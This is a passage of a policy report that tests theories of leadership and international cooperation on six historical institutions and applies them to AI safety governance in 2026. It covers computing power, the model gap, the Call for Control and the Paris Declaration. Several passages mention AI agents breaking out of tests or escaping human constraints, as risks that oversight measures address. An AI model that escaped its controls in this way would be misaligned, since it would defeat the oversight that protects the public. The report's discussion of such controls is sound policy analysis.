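This case is strong evidence against the view that a leading state is necessary, and it fits the idea that states can solve a coordination problem without enforcement. It also counts a little against the expectation that rival arrangements will last, since the states replaced two conventions with one. Thompson and Snidal, in *Institutions and order in world politics*, list similar unions for post (1874), weights and measures (1875) and railway freight (1890). A defender of hegemonic stability theory could reply that all of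 them depended on Britain keeping trade open, but by that reasoning almost any institution of the period would support the theory.

### Civil aviation after the war

In November 1944 more than fifty governments met in Chicago to plan peacetime aviation. The United States, which had called the conference and made most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted its airlines to fly wherever they could find passengers. The British feared that American airlines would dominate the market, so they asked for an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

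The two sides never settled that dispute, and governments have left landing rights largely to deals between pairs of countries. Technical subcommittees at the same conference did agree on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The resulting convention set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which formally came into existence in April 1947 after enough states had ratified. Members fund it on a scale under which the United States pays the most. In 1946 a group of countries agreed to keep weather ships in the North Atlantic, and the United States took on about half the stations.

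Of the six cases, ICAO best supports the leading-state view, because a dominant country organised the talks and carried much of the cost. But at the same conference, that country got common safety rules and failed to get open routes, where one country's airlines would gain at the expense of another's. We would expect this pattern if the kind of good being provided matters most. The Soviet Union stayed away and did not join until 1970, so the organisation worked for a quarter of a century without one of the two superpowers.

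Timing probably helped too. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies with lessons for AI, argues that formal treaties were more likely to succeed as the Second World War ended, and that cooperation since then has come to work mainly through overlapping formal and informal bodies.

### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. WHO members adopted the goal in 1959 but gave it little money for years. The United States committed itself to the goal in May 1965. According to the historian Erez Manela, the Vietnam War was damaging the American image in poor countries, a campaign against malaria was failing, and President Johnson's administration wanted to show that it still cared about development. A properly funded programme began in 1967, when smallpox was killing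 about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, WHO's own history of the smallpox campaign, records about 98 million dollars of international help by 1979, of which 34 million came from WHO's regular budget. The 1966 plan had forecast 48.5 million over ten years. The United States provided almost all the outside help for western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent more than a billion doses of vaccine to several Asian countries and some African ones. The dollar values are rough because so much of the help came in kind. The Center for Global Development, an American research organisation, names the United States as the largest donor and adds that the countries where smallpox was still circulating spent another 200 million, about two-thirds of the total.

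Smallpox eradication is a weakest-link good, because the virus could spread again from any country where it survived. It also saved far more money than it cost. The Center for Global Development calculates that the United States saves its total contributions every 26 days, because it no longer has to vaccinate. Even if it had contributed only a tenth of the $98 million international bill, its savings would have covered the whole bill in 260 days.

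By Olson's reasoning, several rich states should each have been willing to fund the whole programme, yet it was short of money almost to the end. According to a July 1975 forecast, it needed an extra 1.56 million dollars for 1976 and had 345,000 available. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, the programme's American head, Donald Henderson, warned that the money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. The most likely reason for the shortage is that donors had watched the malaria campaign fail and doubted that this one would succeed. A benefit worth fifty times the cost looks much smaller to a government that thinks success is unlikely. Sweden and others gave more once they could see that the strategy was working.

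The case supports the small-group view, since two hostile superpowers and a few other donors supplied the good through a body that could only persuade. It weakens the prediction of competing institutions, although rivalry did help by giving Washington a reason to be seen contributing.

### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within three weeks the G7 leaders and Mikhail Gorbachev had called for an international warning system. On 26 September members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The convention came into force a month later.

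States agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident unusually quickly, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The agency already had a budget, staff and both superpowers as members, so the new duty added little expense. The convention also requires little of states. They don't have to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and each government decides for itself whether a leak at one of its plants is serious enough for others to need to know. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there.

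Companies went further than governments. Walter Marshall, who ran the electricity generating board in England and Wales, led an effort to unite the world's nuclear operators, and in May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. They modelled it on an institute that US utilities had set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Engineers from other members visit a plant, look for weaknesses and report to its operator in confidence. The operators fund the association through dues.

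WANO is a club good that protects against a weakest-link danger, because another Chernobyl anywhere could have turned voters against nuclear power everywhere. Its members had an unusual advantage in that a power company in Japan did not compete with one in France for customers, so it lost nothing by helping it improve. AI developers do compete for the same customers. The confidentiality that made operators willing to be frank also prevents outsiders from checking how well WANO's visits to their plants work.

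Both arrangements show that rival states can provide international goods without a leading state when a shock makes the danger clear to all of them at once. They also fit the view that provision depends on the kind of good, since the treaty covers only warnings, which take few resources to give. Neither supports the leading-state view.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began as a short paragraph in the G7's summit declaration of July 1989. French and American leaders backed it, as Trager recounts, and no government had to ratify anything. It issued its first standards in April 1990. Its membership has since grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added rules on terrorist financing within weeks. Member governments share the cost of a small secretariat in Paris.

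Informal bodies like this have become increasingly common. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, traces an organisation's level of formality partly to domestic politics in its member states, whereas earlier theorists tended to explain it by the problem the organisation was meant to solve. For AI, this suggests that governments may choose a declaration over a treaty because of their legislatures, even where a treaty would work better.

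Money laundering resembles a weakest-link problem because criminals look for the laxest bank. The task force publicly listed 23 countries and territories in 2000 and 2001, and had removed them all by late 2006 after they changed their laws. A small group founded the institution, as Snidal would expect, but the lists relied on American power over dollar payments, which fits Gilpin's view better.

It has changed conduct less than its membership would suggest. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for one whose owner nobody could trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, some of which enforced the rules abroad.

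### Inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. In 1994 the convention's members set up a group to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance. By 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories, and an international organisation would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations.

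The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, along with the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, because a laboratory can grow dangerous germs in ordinary equipment. They also feared that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. That December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the group has not met since. In 2006 members agreed to pay for a three-person support office.

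The United States was more dominant in 2001 than in almost any other year, so dominance alone does not produce institutions. Kindleberger had always said that a leader must be willing as well as able, so the case does not refute his theory. But the theory explains less as a result, because it cannot predict when a leader will be willing.

The failure is just as hard to explain with the small-group view. European governments wanted the protocol and could have gone ahead without the United States, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, but they didn't. A system of visits that left out the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less, and some other governments had their own objections, which they didn't have to defend once the United States had refused. The kind of good the protocol would have provided explains more of the failure. Each state would have opened its own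 laboratories to gain assurance about everyone else's, and one hidden laboratory could have made that assurance worthless.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Distribution of power | Kind of good | Who started it | Who paid | Time taken | What held it together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph union | Several great powers; Britain absent | Coordination problem | France | Each state for its own lines | 10 months from conference to operation | Costlier messages for a state that left |
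| ICAO | United States dominant outside the Soviet bloc | Coordination problem for safety rules | United States | All members, the United States most | About two and a half years from conference to operation | Airlines' need to land abroad |
| Smallpox | Two rival superpowers | Weakest-link good | Soviet Union, later joined by the United States | 98 million dollars from abroad and 200 million from affected countries | 21 years from adoption of the goal to eradication | A shared benefit and persuasion |
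| Nuclear notification and WANO | Two rival superpowers | Incident warnings; a club good for plant visits | Both blocs; plant operators | The IAEA's members; the operators | Six months; three years | Fear of another accident |
| FATF | Several economic powers; United States dominant in finance | Weakest-link good | The G7 | Member governments | 9 months from declaration to first standards | Public lists and access to dollars |
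| Biological weapons protocol | United States dominant | Weakest-link good with a temptation to cheat | The convention's members | Nobody, beyond the cost of the talks | More than six years of talks, then collapse | Nothing |

States with no leader among them founded the telegraph union, eradicated smallpox and set up the nuclear warning system. In the three cases in the table with a leading state, the outcome stayed close to what that state would accept. Founding an institution therefore doesn't seem to require a leading state, but a leading state can often block one. Blocking may have been easier in 2001 because the protocol would have let an international body investigate laboratories that governments and companies wanted to keep closed, while WANO's visitors were fellow operators and the task force mainly judged governments.

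### Tests on larger samples

The earliest systematic tests of hegemonic stability theory concerned trade. In a 1976 article, Krasner compared six periods since 1820 and found that the distribution of power explained how open trade was in only three. Edward Mansfield's *Power, Trade, and War* (1994) found that trade was highest relative to output when power was either highly concentrated or widely spread, and lower in between. If the same were true of institutions, a leader's decline could make cooperation harder at first and easier later.

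Most studies of institutions examine whether they survive. Founding is much harder to study, because datasets omit institutions that states wanted but never built. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) followed 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014. Of these, 36 died outright and another 25 merged with other bodies or were replaced by successors. The concentration of power among members had no significant effect on whether an organisation died.

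Staff size mattered far more. An organisation with more than 50 employees had roughly a tenth to a quarter of a smaller one's yearly risk of death, depending on the statistical model. Only four organisations that large died, including the League of Nations. Strong states may give large staffs to the organisations they value, in which case controlling for staff size would hide some of the leading state's influence. But concentration of power remained statistically insignificant when Debre and Dijkstra left staff size out. With only 36 deaths to analyse, they could still have missed a moderate effect.

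The departure of a powerful member is a more direct test. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations over the same two centuries. They counted 39 cases, each a single year in one organisation, in which a region's leading state, such as Brazil, Germany or the United States, announced its departure. None of the organisations died that year, and only two died later. Losing many members was much more dangerous, and losing about a third roughly tripled the risk of an organisation dying.

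In their model, a leading state's exit cuts an organisation's risk of death by about 100 per cent. That figure should not be taken literally, because the method produces it when no deaths occur in a small group of cases. Leading states may also leave mostly those organisations that are sturdy enough to survive, and some left to force a reform and then came back. The finding still shows that organisations seldom die after a leading state leaves.

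*After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examined 115 occasions between 1945 and 2020 on which the United States left a multilateral institution, cut off its funding or abandoned an agreement it had signed. Because an organisation can stay open and achieve little, the study counted an institution as resilient only if membership, commitment and activity all held steady or grew over the following decade. By that measure, 65 per cent were resilient and the rest decayed. Formal organisations were resilient in 80 per cent of cases and agreements in 55 per cent.

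He also estimated that each additional strong state independent of the United States raised the chance of resilience by about 2.5 percentage points. The chance fell by about 29 points if American participation was essential to the particular problem or Washington was actively undermining the institution. On these averages, it would take around twelve extra strong members to make up for losing the United States where its participation was essential. That matters for AI because American companies build many of the leading models. The estimate deserves some caution because he judged American importance from press coverage and other accounts of each case, and an institution that decayed may have seemed to need Washington more than it did. In a later book manuscript, also called *After Exit*, Heinkelmann-Wild concludes that abandoned institutions last when other Western governments and the institutions'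 own staff take over the leadership.

Evidence on treaties bears more directly on how institutions are founded, since a treaty needs ratifications before it can work. *Cooperation by Treaty* (2016), which Snidal wrote with Karolina Milewicz to test an idea close to his own, analysed states' decisions to ratify prominent post-war treaties. Powerful states that did not depend on the United States supported treaties most strongly when it was not leading, because they then had more chance to shape the terms. *The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (2019), from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, describes a study that points towards leadership instead. It found that ratification by a single country, especially the United States, can persuade others to follow. Both findings can be true, since other powers may step forward when the United States holds back, and smaller states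 may still watch what it does.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations*, which uses data from 1815 to 2015, gives the rivalry view some support. It finds that organisations die often and that states often prefer founding a new one to reforming an old one. But it also finds that organisations with large and varied memberships are more likely to survive, which counts against exclusive blocs. These studies support the leading-state view less than its prominence in the debate would suggest, although none of them can show how many institutions would never have been started without leading states.

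### How far history applies to AI

These six cases prove little because they were not chosen at random. Historians remember most of them because they succeeded, and the list leaves out the many schemes that diplomats dropped after one meeting. A list of military alliances or development banks would have included far more rival institutions. The cases also had several causes at once. ICAO, for example, came from a dominant state, a coordination problem and the end of a world war, and we cannot tell from one case how much each mattered.

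A founding date can also mislead. The smallpox campaign would have passed the existence test in 1959, eight years before it had proper funding.

AI changes faster than the subjects of most of these precedents. Morse code and the smallpox virus stayed much the same for decades, so negotiators could take their time. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a treaty that needed two and a half years to take effect, as ICAO's did, could require tests for models that nobody uses any more. The notification convention and the task force are better guides. Governments moved quickly on the convention because they already had an agency and draft guidelines, and on the task force because they did without a treaty.

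Private ownership of its telegraphs kept Britain out of the telegraph union in 1865. Governments now regulate private companies, such as airlines and banks, on behalf of international bodies. But an evaluator who studies an unreleased AI model may learn a great deal that would help a competing country, whereas a regulator can read a bank's records without learning anything of the kind. Drug companies' objections to laboratory visits in 2001 are therefore probably a closer parallel for AI than banks' complaints about paperwork.

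The most worrying difference is AI's military value. Smallpox vaccine and telegraph tariffs gave no state much advantage in war. When the subject involved weapons, governments either left the weapons out, as they did when they agreed to report nuclear accidents, or failed to agree on inspections, as they did with biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is an exception, since it sends international inspectors into factories and the United States joined it. But Washington had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so it gave up little by agreeing to inspections. Neither the United States nor China has decided that it can do without military AI.

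## Who has the means and the will to lead on AI safety

Kindleberger's requirement that a leader be both able and willing was hard to meet in AI safety in the autumn of 2026. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, did not sign the main declarations on controlling AI, and most of the states that signed had no frontier developer.

Many governments could afford the staff and computers for an evaluation institute. Far fewer could get access to an unreleased model or make a developer delay one that failed a test, because that depends on who has authority over the companies, their data centres and the factories that make their chips.

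### Computing power

The most common figures give the United States 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a February slide from the bank, presents them as estimates for 2025–26 and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

The American and Chinese figures are older than they appear on the slide. They date from May 2025 and come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper from April of that year, put the American share at about three-quarters. The European figure probably comes from a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025). The underlying dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI thought the split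 between countries was broadly representative, but has since retired the dataset.

A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records to trace where AI chips went. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The older estimate of 15 per cent for China is not comparable, because it counted working clusters and this one counts deliveries. Yearly figures are a better guide to the trend. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports that the American share of new computing power was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

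China received 18 per cent of the chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip there was at most about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

All these figures count chips by location, but their users may be elsewhere. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an overview on a finance blog, describes accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained models partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. Governments also own little of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of AI computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Washington can direct American companies' computers only through laws, contracts or persuasion.

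Computing power is still the measure on which AI comes closest to having one dominant state.

### The gap between the best models

The American lead looks much smaller when the models themselves are compared. Heffernan cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports scores on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

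The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about 6.5 months overall. It estimates that American developers use about 16 times as much computing power for training, which alone would give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In September, President Trump put the lead at a year or more, which is closer to what it would be without distillation.

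The gap varies by skill. A joint American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest American models at cyberattacks. That result probably matters more for safety than the Arena score, because a model that people enjoy talking to isn't necessarily dangerous.

A six-month lead gives Washington limited power over other countries. If it refused them its best models, they could download a Chinese model of nearly the same quality within the year. ICAO took two and a half years to begin work, so the United States could not count on keeping its lead while governments negotiated a treaty.

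### The states that supply the chips

American companies design most of the leading chips but rely on other countries to make them. *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, a summary of the AI Index in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación, reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply the fast memory the chips need. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but the company's technology and expertise remain concentrated in Taiwan.

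The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals those machines require and much of the equipment that applies them.

Any of these four could slow AI development everywhere, so power over the inputs is multipolar. But each could do so only by stopping a step in production, and none could make a frontier chip alone. Taiwan has the strongest hold but is the least free to use it, because it relies on the United States for its defence. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the American-led coalition, treats a reliable supply chain as indispensable to its members' economic security. A government that has signed it would find it awkward to withhold supplies over a safety test.

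Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

| Measure | United States | China | Other countries | Distribution of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% together | Close to unipolar |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5 | Bipolar |
| Capability of the best models | In the lead | About 6.5 months behind | Further behind | Bipolar |
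| Making advanced chips | Designs them | Makes weaker ones with older machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan each control a step | Multipolar |

Whether the AI world is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depends on the measure used. For judging who can provide AI safety, the most useful measure is probably authority over frontier developers, because a government with that authority can order tests and demand incident reports. The United States or China has authority over nearly all of these developers.

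### American willingness

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He said he would encourage the technology and not "rein it in". His reason was the race with China, according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*, which quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he had rejected.

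A week later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary code. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each should have four layers of control:

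- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

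Other countries could still benefit, because if the controls stop an American agent from breaking out of a test, they protect a hospital in Portugal as well as one in Ohio. This is what Blomquist and colleagues meant by safety as a by-product of a great power's own policy. But the accord is weak as an international arrangement because foreign governments have no part in it. They don't receive the auditors' reports, and they can't object if a company changes its auditor. A defender could reply that voluntary codes often come before law, and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into regulation "over time". The Financial Action Task Force also started without a treaty, but it could publicly list the countries that failed to meet its standards.

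Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the planned dialogue with China should guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and help keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He spoke of showing how two nations could combine competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", and warned that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between them.

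The American government was therefore willing to cooperate with the one state that could match it, on terms that either side could abandon. It signed neither of the autumn's two declarations on AI safety, although it remained a member of the evaluation network NAAIMES. Unlike Kindleberger's stabiliser, it offered to make no sacrifices for countries outside the bargain.

### Chinese willingness

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about international cooperation. President Xi said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, and China founded WAICO that month. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control at all times. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and, in February 2025, the Paris AI summit statement, which the United States refused to sign.

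The strongest warning came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the journal's editors probably would not have printed it if the leadership considered the subject foolish.

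None of this made China willing to slow down. In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower AI development, and Beijing and Trump both rejected the idea. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A country that trails by half a year also has a reason to refuse, because a pause of equal length on both sides would leave the gap unchanged.

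Governments can easily endorse "human control" because the phrase has more than one meaning. It can mean that outside experts should be able to check whether a model obeys its operators, or that the state should have the last word over what AI does inside its borders, which requires no foreign evaluators. China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration, the two texts in which other governments asked for independent testing. European governments wrote both texts, which may partly explain why China did not sign.

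China also lacks some of the means it would need to lead. It has more authority over its own developers than any European country has over the leading American ones, but it has little computing power to spare and cannot make American companies do anything. It is more willing than the United States to found institutions and has paid for an organisation of its own, but that organisation has no testing function.

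### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, the day before Trump's speech, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement during the General Assembly. The original text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The version the Dutch government published the next day listed 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

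The statement calls on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

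The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, create an agency, define any thresholds, promise money or set a deadline for anyone to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The first signatories also included South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, all of which had signed up to WAICO in July. At least some countries saw no conflict between joining a Chinese organisation and asking for stronger tests than it offers.

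Besides the United States and China, Stanciuc lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees on 22 September. Most of the signatories had little power over developers on their own. Germany and the other EU signatories were exceptions because they can act through the EU's large market and its AI Act. Canada could also regulate Cohere, a developer based there.

### The Paris Declaration

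Three of those absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a more detailed text seven weeks later, at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies as first signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

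Their first commitment was a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. It would focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them.

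Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices. A company that already lets some outsiders test its models could satisfy this by carrying on as before. Governments recognised that the law needs to settle who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

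The third was to share information and build early-warning systems. The wording is weakest on incident sharing, the hardest part. The signatories recognised "the value of" aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments went further on protecting whistleblowers and committed to offering secure and confidential channels.

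The declaration has two advantages over the Call. It commits those who signed it, where the Call mostly asks others to act, and its signatories include two of the three companies with the strongest models. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the third, Google, stayed out, as did Meta, and found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed Trump's accord in September, so they can't have objected to outside auditors as such. They may have preferred to make promises to a government that had ruled out enforcing them.

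By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to get access to markets. That condition would make the declaration a club like the one Nordhaus proposed for climate, with a penalty for staying out. The declaration contains no such condition, and Britain, Japan and Canada would each risk a quarrel with Washington by adopting one.

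To make the group more capable, Macron also proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build a frontier open-source model together, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a South Korean article on the General Assembly. The participants would then have a strong model of their own to test and less to lose if an American company cut them off, but they would also have joined the race to build frontier AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he said France intends to compete and that countries must be able to audit the models they use.

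### Bridgetown and the UN's plans for 2027

The UN has much broader membership than either declaration but much less power over developers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the countries taking part had never joined an AI debate before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

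On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, alongside the panel's second meeting. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were expected to attend. The agenda excluded military uses of AI.

At the summit, Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted comparable assessments and common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents, and more countries able to test AI in their own conditions. He did not want one set of rules for everyone. Amandeep Singh Gill,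 his technology envoy, stressed that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

Countries without AI industries have good reasons to want international cooperation on AI safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Mottley said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off systems it has bought. A country the size of Barbados acting alone could hardly get such terms from a large developer.

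Funding was the obvious gap. Guterres has proposed a fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, with initial pledges of about 3 billion dollars, but the hosts' declaration names no donors, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about 764 billion dollars on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. The 3 billion dollars equals about a day and a half of that spending.

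Several meetings in 2027 could take the idea further. The General Assembly has scheduled the second Global Dialogue for New York, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in June. Guterres's one-year target falls in November, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026 and could only promise to recommend the subject to his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen.

Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, may matter more than any of these. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during it, according to Stanciuc. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the larger middle powers, and is small enough to bargain. But either the United States or China can refuse, as both did with the two declarations.

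### Ability and willingness compared

| Actor | Ability | Willingness by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most computing power, the leading developers and legal authority over them | A voluntary code at home and a dialogue with China; opposed to international oversight |
| China | Strong developers and authority over them; weaker chips | Founded its own organisation and supports human control; rejected a slowdown |
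| European Union and its members | A large market and a law that covers developers selling there; little computing power | The Commission and many members signed the Call; France, Finland and the Netherlands signed first in Paris |
| Britain, Japan and Canada | Expert staff and some influence with American companies; Japan also controls chip materials | All signed in Paris; Britain hopes to broker a wider deal |
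| Taiwan and South Korea | Could stop the supply of chips or memory | Not among the first signatories of either text; South Korea plans a global AI hub for development |
| United Nations | Can convene almost every government; no authority over developers | Strongly in favour, with no budget for it |

With a few exceptions, the more able a state is to lead on AI safety, the less willing it is. One reason is that a state with no frontier developer gives up little by demanding tests. If France's Mistral caught up with OpenAI, French officials might object more to mandatory testing before release. These governments would therefore probably sacrifice less than their signatures suggest.

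Washington did not stop American companies from signing in Paris, although its June order to Anthropic had shown how far it could restrict them. Perhaps it saw no threat in a declaration without enforcement. If so, it might react differently to one with market penalties.

### Whether the willing states form a k-group

A coalition without the United States and China could be a k-group for some safety goods, meaning its members would gain from providing them even if nobody else paid, but not for others.

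Evaluation methods and common formats are the easiest to provide. They cost little, the coalition's members benefit whether or not the two powers help, and several members already have institutes that can do the work. The repository of test results promised in Paris is also in this category.

Testing models before release is harder, because the coalition needs the developers to cooperate. Suppose that testing all six leading developers' models would be worth 120 in total to the 32 states that signed the Call, or 20 per developer, and that the testing body costs 30. If two developers cooperate, the states together gain 10, but if one of the two drops out, they lose 10.

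Whether a k-group exists also depends on how the benefit is spread.

| Distribution of the 40 | Benefit to each state | Smallest group that gains by paying 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal among 32 states | 1.25 | 25 states |
| Four large states receive 8 each and 28 small ones share 8 | 8 for a large state, about 0.29 for a small one | 4 states |

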